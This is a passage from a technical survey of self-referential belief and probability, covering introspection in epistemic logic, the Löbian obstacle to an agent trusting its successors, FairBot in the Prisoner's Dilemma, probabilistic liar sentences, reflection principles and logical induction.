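If every chain of possibilities ends, every sentence gets a truth value, which can be worked out backwards from the last state. In that state, Ann considers nothing possible, so she believes everything, including L, and L is false. One state earlier, she considers only the last state possible, so she does not believe L, and L is true. In the state before that, L is false again. But every chain then ends in a state where Ann's beliefs are contradictory. Even if she is consistent now, she must consider it possible that she is inconsistent, or consider it possible that she considers this possible, and so on down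 the chain.

### Weakening introspection

Ahrenbach proposes keeping self-reference and ordinary logic and giving up introspection. In his two systems, Ann's beliefs are consistent and closed under implication. She believes everything she knows, and everything she knows is true. She has neither positive nor negative introspection about her beliefs, so she may believe the coin shows heads without believing that she believes it.

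The systems set different conditions for belief. In the stronger one, Ann believes something only if she does not believe that she fails to know it. Ahrenbach calls this "reasonable belief". In the weaker one, she believes something only if she does not know that she fails to know it. He rejects the stricter rule that Ann must believe she knows whatever she believes, partly because it would make her overconfident and partly because it would restore positive introspection.

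Löb's theorem does not follow in either system. Ahrenbach's counterexample has two states. In both, Ann considers only the second state possible, and in the second state the coin shows tails. She therefore doesn't believe heads in either state, so "if I believe heads, then heads" is true in the second. Because that is the only state she considers possible, in the first state she believes this conditional without believing heads.

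Both systems still become inconsistent once the self-referential sentence N is in the language, because they keep the principle of truth and necessitation for knowledge, and Montague's proof needs nothing else. Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb safe" if each of its operators either fails one of the conditions of Löb's theorem or allows inconsistent belief. The Knower paradox shows that a logic can be Löb safe and still become inconsistent when self-reference is added. Ahrenbach briefly considers dropping the principle of truth instead, and suggests that both kinds of introspection could then coexist with self-reference. They could, but only because Ann would "know" every sentence, by the earlier argument about negative introspection and L.

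The part of the proposal that concerns only belief does better. Closure, consistency and necessitation are compatible with L if Ann has no introspection. Suppose Ann's beliefs change in stages, and at each stage she believes exactly the sentences that were true at the previous one. If L is true at one stage, she believes it at the next, which makes it false there. At the stage after that she no longer believes it, so it is true again. After the first few stages, her beliefs at each stage are consistent and closed. A proof can use necessitation only a finite number of times, so everything it proves is true from some stage onward. A contradiction is not true at any stage, so it cannot be proved.

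Introspection has to be given up on this picture because Ann is right about what she believed a moment ago, which in the case of L differs from what she believes now. *Languages with Self-Reference II*, which starts from Montague's and Thomason's results, also treats as central the idea that an agent's beliefs may change over time. Such a theory describes an agent that is still reasoning, whereas S5 and KD45 describe one that has finished.

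### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem limits what an agent that reasons by proof can prove about a successor that uses the same proof system. For example, a program might control a robot arm and make a movement only if it has proved that the movement is safe. It can replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The original program can prove that whenever its successor makes a movement, a proof exists that the movement is safe. To conclude that the movement is safe, it also needs the principle "if our system proves that this movement is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove an instance of this principle only for a movement that it can already prove safe.

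In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The original program acts on proofs it has found, but it can't approve a copy of itself that will act on proofs nobody has seen yet. It could check each of the copy's possible movements in advance, but then it would have done the copy's work itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting what the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, lists an agent's reasoning about its own future versions among the problems of keeping self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

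One remedy is to let each generation use a weaker system than the last. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so a program that uses system 10 can approve a successor that uses system 9. After ten generations, no weaker system is left. Starting from an infinite ordinal doesn't prevent this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Later programs can also prove less than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what self-improvement was supposed to achieve.

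One can also number the systems upward, so that system 0 contains a principle that system 1's proofs are reliable, system 1 contains the same principle about system 2, and so on. The simplest version is inconsistent. System 0 can prove that raising every system number in one of its own proofs by one produces a proof in system 1. It can then prove that its own proofs are reliable, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

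Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this step by having system *n* trust system *n* + 1 only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. If ZF is consistent, the condition is true for every number, and the program can confirm each case by calculation. But it can't prove the condition for all numbers at once, so it can't carry out the general translation. The resulting systems are consistent and never get weaker, but each of them proves that ZF contains a contradiction. A program using them would have a false belief if ZF is consistent, and it could trust its successors only because of that belief.

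Their other construction adds an unknown number *k* to the language. As long as *k* is greater than zero, a proof of some claim about *k* allows the program to accept the same claim about *k* − 1. Each generation lowers the number by one. The system is consistent however large *k* is, but the program never determines its value. It is also unclear what *k* stands for, or what it would mean for an agent to have beliefs about it. Both constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither is a plausible account of how an agent should think.

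In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of relying on proof. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch conditions under which such an agent has no reason to modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

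In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every observation it might make. If the environment rewards only behaviour, and not how the agent arrives at it, then any policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as some policy without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, and no earlier self has to trust a later one.

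In the other version, the agent decides about one observation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Demski and colleagues rule out such traps by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. The agent then doesn't want to modify itself. But they say that most of the agent's trust in itself comes from this assumption, under which it already believes that its decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, and they present all of their results as preliminary sketches.

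### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also give an agent a useful belief that would be hard to reach otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two copies will cooperate and no defector can exploit them. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that such a program would defect against one that behaves identically but is formatted differently.

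A program called FairBot looks at behaviour instead. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each appears to be waiting for the other. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that they cooperate, and Levine gives the argument:

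1. Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If Peano Arithmetic proves C, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. So C is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the source code of the two programs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it. In other words, it proves "if C is provable, then C".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

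C is like Henkin's sentence in that its provability makes it true, which holds for C because both programs act on proofs of it. Neither program needs to believe that its proofs are reliable in general, only that its proofs of C are. FairBot also can't be exploited as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will.

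The same argument can produce the worse outcome. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect will both defect, even though this rule looks more generous than FairBot's. If Peano Arithmetic proves that both defect, each will find the proof and defect. This implication is itself provable in Peano Arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem both defect. What the programs search for therefore determines whether the self-fulfilling belief leads to cooperation or defection.

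Ahrenbach explains why this reasoning is consistent when S5 is not. "Provable" obeys closure, positive introspection and necessitation, but Peano Arithmetic does not include the assumption that whatever it can prove is true, or even that it never proves a contradiction. He regards such an agent as a specialist in mathematics rather than a model of a rational person dealing with the outside world. He leaves open whether agents that follow his own logics would cooperate.

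FairBot as described may search forever. Andrew Critch proposed a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and used a bounded form of Löb's theorem to argue that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists the required limit as an open problem. He asks, for one standard proof system, how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem must be than the proof of its premise, and whether the extra length grows only polynomially. Without such a bound, the theorem shows that two programs with enough time will cooperate, but not whether any program that could be run in practice has enough time.

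## Credences in sentences that mention those credences

In the paradoxes of the previous section, an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, and both options cause trouble. An agent with credences has more options, because it can assign the sentence a number between 0 and 1. But the diagonal lemma also produces sentences about those numbers. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "Ann's credence in M is at most 0.5". Philosophers call such a sentence a probabilistic liar.

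Suppose Ann's credences are coherent, which here means they obey the laws of probability. Then her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and she gives provably equivalent sentences the same credence. Suppose also that she is introspective, meaning she is certain of what her credences are.

- If her credence in M is at most 0.5, she is certain that it is. This is what M says, so her credence in M must be 1.
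- If her credence in M is above 0.5, she is certain that it is. This is what M denies, so her credence in M must be 0.

No credence in M is stable. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) uses this kind of instability to prove that coherence and introspection conflict once the language contains sentences that mention the agent's credence in them.

She also describes an everyday case, adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice can't hide what she thinks from her insecure boss, who will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in this position should not believe that her boss works this way, because she would then have to regard herself as reliably wrong about her own promotion. Ann can't follow this advice, because the equivalence between M and the claim about her credence is a theorem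 of arithmetic.

### Caie's argument for incoherent credences

In a 2013 paper, Michael Caie argued that agents like Ann may have to give up coherence. He measured the error of a credence by its squared distance from the sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Squared error usually favours coherence. Suppose Bob has a credence of 0.6 in heads and also 0.6 in tails. Whichever side is up, his total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If he changed both credences to 0.5, his total error would be 0.5 either way. In 1998, James Joyce argued for coherence on the grounds that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth however things turn out.

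The coin lands the same way whatever Bob thinks, but M's truth depends on Ann's credence in it:

| Credence in M | Credence in not-M | M is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | true | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | false | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | true | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The best coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.5. The incoherent pair (0.5, 0) halves this, and no other pair does as well. If Ann should have the most accurate credences available to her, she should therefore be incoherent. (Caie's own sentence has "below 0.5" in place of "at most 0.5", which makes (0.5, 1) the best pair.)

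The pair (0.5, 0) still fails Joyce's comparison, because the coherent pair (0.75, 0.25) has a smaller error whether M is true (0.125 against 0.25) or false (1.125 against 1.25). But if Ann moved to (0.75, 0.25), she would make M false and raise her error from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie holds that she should judge each pair only by the error she would have if she adopted it. He concludes that rationality can require incoherence, and argues that other standard defences of coherence need the same correction.

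### What else the argument would require

Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's rule has much stranger consequences than incoherence. Suppose Ann considers M together with the sentence "M and M". The rule requires her to have a credence of 0.5 in M, which makes both sentences true, and a credence of 1 in "M and M", even though she can see that the two sentences are equivalent.

The rule can even favour negative credences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when Ann's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. If her credence is 0.5, the sentence is false and her squared error is 0.25, the lowest she can get with a credence from 0 to 1. If her credence is −0.25, the sentence is also false, but her squared error is 0.0625. Ruling out negative credences takes a separate assumption that accuracy doesn't support.

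Caie's rule also violates introspection, even though one of his reasons for giving up coherence was that it conflicts with introspection. If Ann's credence in M is 0.5, she gives only 0.5 to the claim that her credence in M is at most 0.5, although that claim is true.

The recommended credences also depend on how one measures error, whereas the usual argument for coherence works with many measures. Campbell-Moore gives a sentence that is true if Ann's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. With squared error, the best credences in the sentence and its negation are (0.6, 0.2), which have a total error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, compared with 0.25 for (0.5, 0). With absolute error, (0.5, 0) is best, with a total of 0.5 compared with 0.6 for (0.6, 0.2).

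Betting doesn't resolve the matter. Suppose Ann will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if M is true, at a price equal to her credence in M. If her credence is 0.5, then M is true and anyone who buys the ticket for $0.50 is sure to gain $0.50. At every other credence, someone can win more from her. Keeping such losses low on average means minimising unsquared distance. A rule based on losses can therefore disagree with one based on squared error. Campbell-Moore concludes that Ann should not bet at her credences in a case like this.

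These results don't refute Caie's rule, since someone could accept them all, but they suggest that it measures something other than how well Ann's beliefs fit her evidence. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, followed by Campbell-Moore, make a related distinction between the accuracy of credences and the benefits of adopting them. A credence of 0.5 looks good in the table partly because having it makes M true, but beliefs aren't supposed to fit the world by changing it.

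### Estimating accuracy from where one stands

Campbell-Moore proposes that Ann should use her current credences to judge the alternatives. One way to do this, if her credences are 1/3 in M and 2/3 in not-M, is to use them as probabilities to calculate the expected error of each alternative. But any coherent credences pass this test, including some absurd ones. Campbell-Moore gives the example of Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so they have the lowest expected error when they are used to calculate it, even though her credence in heads is actually 0.

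Campbell-Moore therefore uses Ann's actual credences to determine whether M is true. When her credence in M is 1/3, M is true, so the most accurate pair is (1, 0). Once Ann adopts that pair, M is false and the most accurate pair is (0, 1), which makes M true again if she adopts it. This approach avoids the oddities of Caie's rule, but Ann never reaches a pair that is still the most accurate once she has adopted it.

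Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* gets stable beliefs by dropping the requirement that every credence be a single number. It applies Kripke's method, which leaves some sentences without a truth value, to a set of possible states with probabilities. A sentence's lower probability is the total probability of the states in which the method makes it true. Its upper probability also includes the states in which it has no truth value. If Ann gives heads 0.7, then "heads or M" is true in every state with heads and has no truth value in the others, so its lower probability is 0.7 and its upper probability is 1. M itself has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

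The tautology "M or not M" has the same range, so Ann is not certain of every tautology, and her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Giving up those laws lets her keep a form of introspection, which Campbell-Moore states with a truth predicate: if it is true that Ann's credence in a sentence is at least some number, she is certain that it is. The condition is not met for M and 0.5, because the claim that Ann's credence in M is at least 0.5 is neither true nor false.

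In another version, Ann has a set of ordinary credence functions instead of a range. A set whose members give M credences of 0 and 1 is stable. If her credence were 0, M would be true and 1 would be the best credence, and if it were 1, M would be false and 0 would be best. Each credence makes the other one best, so the set stays the same. Campbell-Moore suggests that one could describe such a set as minimising its own estimated error, but leaves the details open. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, also abandons a single number and argues that rational agents should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar. This seems sensible for someone who only has to form an opinion, but it is less helpful to someone who has to price a bet on M.

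### Knowing a credence to any precision

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, keeps coherence and single-number credences but slightly weakens introspection. Instead of a truth predicate, its language contains a symbol P for the agent's own credences, and the agent's beliefs about those credences are nearly right. MIRI announced the work in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

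Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If Ann's credence in rain is 0.3, she is certain that her credence is between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001. These intervals are open, meaning they exclude their endpoints. The principle does not require her to be certain that her credence is exactly 0.3.

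This small gap is enough to make a credence in M possible. Consider what each credence would require of Ann:

| Ann's credence in M | What she must be certain of | Credences in M that allow this |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | It is below 0.5 | 1 only |
| Exactly 0.5 | It is as close to 0.5 as anyone cares to specify | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.5 | It is above 0.5 | 0 only |

The principle allows Ann only one credence in M, which is 0.5. She is then certain that this credence is within a millionth of 0.5, but her credence that it is at most 0.5 is only 0.5. If she learned that it was exactly 0.5, she would be certain of M, and her credence would no longer be 0.5. If the principle used closed intervals, the paradox would return, because a credence of exactly 0.5 would fall in the interval from 0 to 0.5 and Ann would have to be certain that it did. In the comments on an online *Walkthrough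 of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader corrects a mistake of this kind in the statement of the principle.

Ann needs credences in every sentence at once, including sentences about her credences in other sentences, so checking them one by one isn't enough. The proof generalises the table by assigning to each coherent credence function P the set of all coherent functions that are certain of every open-interval fact about P. Any function that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle.

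An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function exists. The theorem applies to a compact, convex set of points, each of which comes with a collection of points from the same set. The coherent functions form such a set, since any average of two of them is coherent and so is any limit of a sequence of them. The collections must meet three conditions:

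1. No collection is empty. A function that is certain of every fact about P is coherent, because one can interpret the symbol in the language as standing for P itself.
2. Each collection is convex. If two functions are certain of a statement, their average is too.
3. The collections don't jump. Suppose a sequence of functions approaches P, and a function from each one's collection approaches some function R. Then R must belong to P's collection. If P gives a sentence a credence strictly between a and b, the functions approaching P eventually do so too. The functions approaching R are from then on certain of this, and therefore so is R.

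The third condition fails for exact introspection. If Ann's credence in M is below 0.5, the only credence it allows is 1, and just above 0.5 this drops to 0. With a jump like this, there may be no credence that allows itself. The second row of the table fills in the jump.

### Certain of something false

Ann's credence in M causes no problem, but her credence in a similar sentence does. Let U be equivalent to "Ann's credence in U is less than 1". If her credence in U were less than 1, she would be certain of this by the reflection principle, and so certain of U, which is a contradiction. Her credence in U must therefore be 1. But U is true only if her credence in it is less than 1, so she is certain of a false sentence.

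Ann is also certain that her credence in U is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on for every number below 1 that she can name. These certainties can't be shown to contradict each other in a finite proof, but no real number is less than 1 and greater than every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Ann's description of her credence would fit a number that is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount.

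Her credences therefore violate a condition that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, which is closely related to countable additivity. Under this condition, the probability that some whole number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. For every n, Ann gives probability 0 to the claim that her credence in U is below 1 − 1/n, but she gives probability 1 to the claim that it is below 1 − 1/n for some n. The universal type space of the coin relies on countable additivity, and its language contains no sentence like U. An agent that can express U and satisfies the reflection principle can't satisfy Gaifman's condition.

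Restoring Gaifman's condition for ordinary arithmetic alone would also have a drawback. An agent that satisfied it and was certain of the basic facts of addition and multiplication would be certain of every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function of this general kind, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

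The 2013 proof has practical limits too. It shows that a suitable credence function exists without giving a way to compute one. No program could compute it in any case, because a program with coherent credences in all sentences, including certainty in the axioms of arithmetic, could be used to settle every arithmetical question consistently, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. (Later approaches let a program revise its credences as it computes, or let a device answer borderline questions at random.)

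More than one credence function can satisfy the reflection principle. Campbell-Moore mentions a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at least 0.5. She will succeed if her credence is 1 and fail if it is 0. Both credences satisfy the principle, and neither Kakutani's theorem nor coherence gives her a reason to prefer the one that leads to success.

### Axioms for an agent's own probabilities

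Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, ask which laws an agent's probabilities can obey. "Typefree" means that a single probability symbol applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, so there are no levels like Tarski's. Their basic system has the following main principles:

- Every probability is between 0 and 1.
- The probability of "not P" is 1 minus the probability of P.
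- The probability of "P or Q" is the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability of "P and Q", and it is never lower than either of the separate ones.
- A purely mathematical statement has probability 1 exactly if it is true.
- Whatever the system proves has probability 1 (necessitation).

The system does not include the assumption that every sentence with probability 1 is true, which together with necessitation would lead to the Knower paradox. Cieśliński and colleagues do not think its omission is a serious drawback, since someone may reasonably give probability 1 to a simple observation that is not a necessary truth.

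But they prove that positive introspection can't be added as an axiom. In its probabilistic form, it says that if a sentence has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that it does. The proof uses U again:

1. The system proves "if U has probability 1, then U is false", because U says that its probability is less than 1. By necessitation, this conditional has probability 1.
2. Therefore, if it has probability 1 that U has probability 1, then "not U" has probability 1 as well.
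3. Suppose U has probability 1. By positive introspection, it has probability 1 that it does, so by step 2 "not U" has probability 1. But U and "not U" can't both have probability 1, so U has a lower probability.
4. This is what U says, so the system has proved U. By necessitation, U has probability 1, which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 applies necessitation to a conclusion that depends on positive introspection. This is legitimate only if positive introspection is an axiom, so that the agent is certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that an agent might satisfy positive introspection for every sentence without being certain that it does.

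The same distinction applies to the 2013 reflection principle. It implies that if a sentence has a probability below 1, the agent is certain that it does. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this form of negative introspection can't be an axiom either. It would let the system prove that U has probability 1, as in the argument above. By necessitation, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain that U is false. So an agent may satisfy the reflection principle, but if it is certain of the basic axioms and their consequences, it can't be certain that it satisfies the principle.

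An agent can consistently be certain of the converse of positive introspection, the rule that if it is certain that it is certain of something, then it is certain of that thing. Cieśliński and colleagues prove this with a model in which every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

A principle about trusting one's own credences, which Bas van Fraassen called uncontroversial, fails for the sentence U. The principle is that Ann's credence in a sentence, on the supposition that her credence in it is a, should be a. "My credence in U is 1" is equivalent to "not U". Suppose Ann gives "my credence in U is 1" positive probability. On the supposition that it is true, the principle requires her to be certain of U, but the supposition implies that U is false. She must therefore give it probability 0, which makes her certain of U. The system proves that she is certain of U, so by necessitation she is also certain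 that her credence in U is 1. This contradicts her giving that sentence probability 0.

Van Fraassen's better-known principle applies the same rule to Ann's future credences. If she supposes that tomorrow she will have a credence of 0.8 in rain, her credence in rain on that supposition should be 0.8 now. Critics usually object that she might expect to take a drug that will cloud her judgment. Cieśliński and colleagues add that even a clear-headed agent can have trouble with the principle. If Ann learns nothing overnight and keeps the same credences, trusting tomorrow's credences amounts to trusting today's, and the argument about U applies.

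### Adding countable additivity

Cieśliński and colleagues also study a stronger system that includes Gaifman's condition. The system is consistent, but an argument adapted from Vann McGee shows that it cannot correctly describe any agent. The argument uses a sentence V that is equivalent to "putting 'it has probability 1 that' in front of V some number of times produces a false sentence".

Suppose V is false. Then the result is true however many times one writes the phrase. Writing it once gives the sentence "V has probability 1". Writing it two or more times gives sentences that together mean that every result has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the probability that all the results are true is then 1, so "not V" has probability 1. V and "not V" can't both have probability 1, so V is true.

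Since the system proves V, it also proves, by necessitation, that V has probability 1, that this claim itself has probability 1, and so on. But V is the claim that one of these sentences is false. The system never proves which one, so no finite proof reaches a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this defect almost as bad as inconsistency. They recommend the basic system, whose theorems are all true under an interpretation with the ordinary whole numbers.

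The basic system barely constrains Ann's credence in M. One of its interpretations gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. In that interpretation, M is true if its probability is 0 and false if its probability is 1. An agent can therefore satisfy all the axioms and still be as wrong about M as possible.

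## Logical induction: beliefs that are revised while the agent computes

An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability can't be unsure about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the laws of probability forbid giving a sentence less credence than something that implies it. The agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. No program can meet this standard for every sentence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a program that meets a weaker standard. The program assigns credences to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer.

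MIRI explains why the obvious approach, starting with some computable credences and updating them on each new theorem, fails. Every correct hypothesis is uncomputable, so the agent starts without one, and its credences swing wildly as it learns more theorems.

Credences that only have to become coherent in the limit are much easier to get. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* builds some from a construction of Solomon Feferman's, which goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0. A program can approach this list of accepted sentences by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its list whenever it finds a contradiction. Its answer for each sentence eventually stops changing, although no general method can determine when. Logicians call such a list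 limit computable. But the program's answers may be worthless until it finds the relevant contradictions, so an agent also needs a standard for its credences while it is still computing.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues base their standard on betting. Suppose an agent, Ann, gets her credences from a program that announces a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If Ann's price for a sentence is 75 cents, her credence in it is 0.75, and she will buy or sell shares at that price.

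Meanwhile, a slower program proves theorems. By day *n* it might have listed every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. An assignment of true or false to all sentences is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything on the list true and respects the rules for "not", "and" and "or".

Other programs, called traders, bet against Ann. On day *n*, a trader produces a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The time this takes must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The size of the trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

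A trader exploits Ann if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could gain. Its possible gains and losses each day are those it would have under each plausible assignment. Suppose Ann always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. The trader pays $5, and once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, its shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible assignment.

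Ann is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits her. These traders can use only the logical facts that a fast program can find, whereas the opponent in the traditional betting arguments for coherence can use any logical fact, and so can exploit any agent that doesn't know every theorem.

This condition implies that Ann's price for each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. It also implies that the limiting prices are coherent. Ann learns patterns before she can prove the individual cases. If a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then her price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Ann comes to expect one of these outputs for the *n*th input by day *n*,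 perhaps centuries before anyone could finish running the program on that input. If she did not, a trader could buy the underpriced sentences and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next claim after checking enough of the earlier ones. Where there is no pattern to find, she learns frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, her credence that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

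### Setting the prices

Ann has to take the traders' orders into account when she sets prices, but those orders depend on her prices. She can find prices that fit the orders they produce because the orders change continuously with the prices. Suppose there is one sentence and one trader, who at price *p* wants 10 × (0.8 − *p*) shares, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm uses a rule that adds the number of shares wanted to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.7, the trader wants one share, so the rule moves the price up to 1. At 0.9, the trader wants to sell one, so the rule moves the price down to 0. At 0.8, the trader wants no shares, so the rule leaves the price unchanged.

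With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, because the rule is continuous. At those prices, the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't gain whichever sentences are true. A program can write down fractions, but the exact prices may not be fractions. The algorithm therefore tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which limits its total gain over all days to at most $1.

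The algorithm deals with every trader at once by combining them into one. It lists all the fast traders and uses the first *n* of them on day *n*. Each trader has many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps the combined losses below about $2. If any trader on the list could exploit Ann, the combined trader could too, with smaller stakes. But the combined trader never gains as much as $1, so no trader on the list can exploit Ann.

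### What Ann learns about her own credences

Since Ann's prices come from a program, Peano Arithmetic can express claims about them, such as "Ann's price for this sentence on day 100 is between 0.7 and 0.9", so her language needs no special symbol for belief. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues contrast this with epistemic logic, which adds operators for knowledge or belief.

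The introspection theorem is about sequences of such claims. It applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a fast program can write down, with a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day. The bounds may depend on Ann's prices in the same continuous way as a trader's orders. One also chooses a margin δₙ for each day, a positive fraction that a fast program can compute and that shrinks towards 0. The theorem then says that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day *n*:

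- If Ann's credence in φₙ is more than δₙ inside the bounds, her credence that it lies between aₙ and bₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If her credence in φₙ is at least δₙ outside the bounds, her credence that it lies between them is below εₙ.

Suppose φₙ is "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", the bounds are 0.05 and 0.2, and the margin is 1/*n*, which is 0.01 on day 100. If Ann's credence in φ₁₀₀ is 0.1, it is inside the bounds by more than the margin, so she should be confident that her credence lies between the bounds. How confident she should be depends on ε₁₀₀. The theorem gives no value for ε₁₀₀, which could be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing on that day.

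If Ann's credence is within the margin of a bound, the theorem does not constrain her. The 2013 reflection principle left a similar gap at the endpoints of its intervals. Ann's credences are computable, unlike those of the agent in the 2013 principle, but she approaches certainty about them only as she learns the pattern.

### A sentence that is true if its price is below 0.8

For each day *n*, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Mₙ that is true if and only if Ann's price for Mₙ on day *n* is below 0.8. A fast program can write these sentences down, so the traders can bet on them.

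Suppose her price for that day's sentence is below 0.79 on infinitely many days. On each of these days the low price makes Mₙ true. A trader can buy a share for less than 79 cents, wait until the share is certain to be worth $1, and then buy another when the price is next this low. It gains more than 21 cents each time and never risks more than a dollar. If the price is instead above 0.81 on infinitely many days, Mₙ is false on those days, and a trader can sell shares for more than 81 cents that turn out to be worthless. Ann would be exploitable in both cases, so her price must eventually stay between 0.79 and 0.81. (To respect continuity, the first trader starts with a tiny purchase just below 0.8 and works up to a full share at 0.79.)

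The same argument works for any narrower band around 0.8, even one that shrinks from day to day. The proof in the 2016 paper uses a width of 1/*n* on day *n*, but it would work for any width that a fast program can compute, so the price is eventually within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.8.

The algorithm limits how much the combined trader can gain when the price is just below 0.8, even though at 0.7999, for example, Mₙ is true and a share that costs about 80 cents is worth $1. A trader that would buy many shares at 0.7999 and none at 0.8 must buy very few at some price in between, and the algorithm searches for such a price. On day 10, the combined trader may gain at most 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, about a tenth of a cent. Each true share bought near 80 cents gains 20 cents, so the combined trader can't buy more than about 0.005 of a share.

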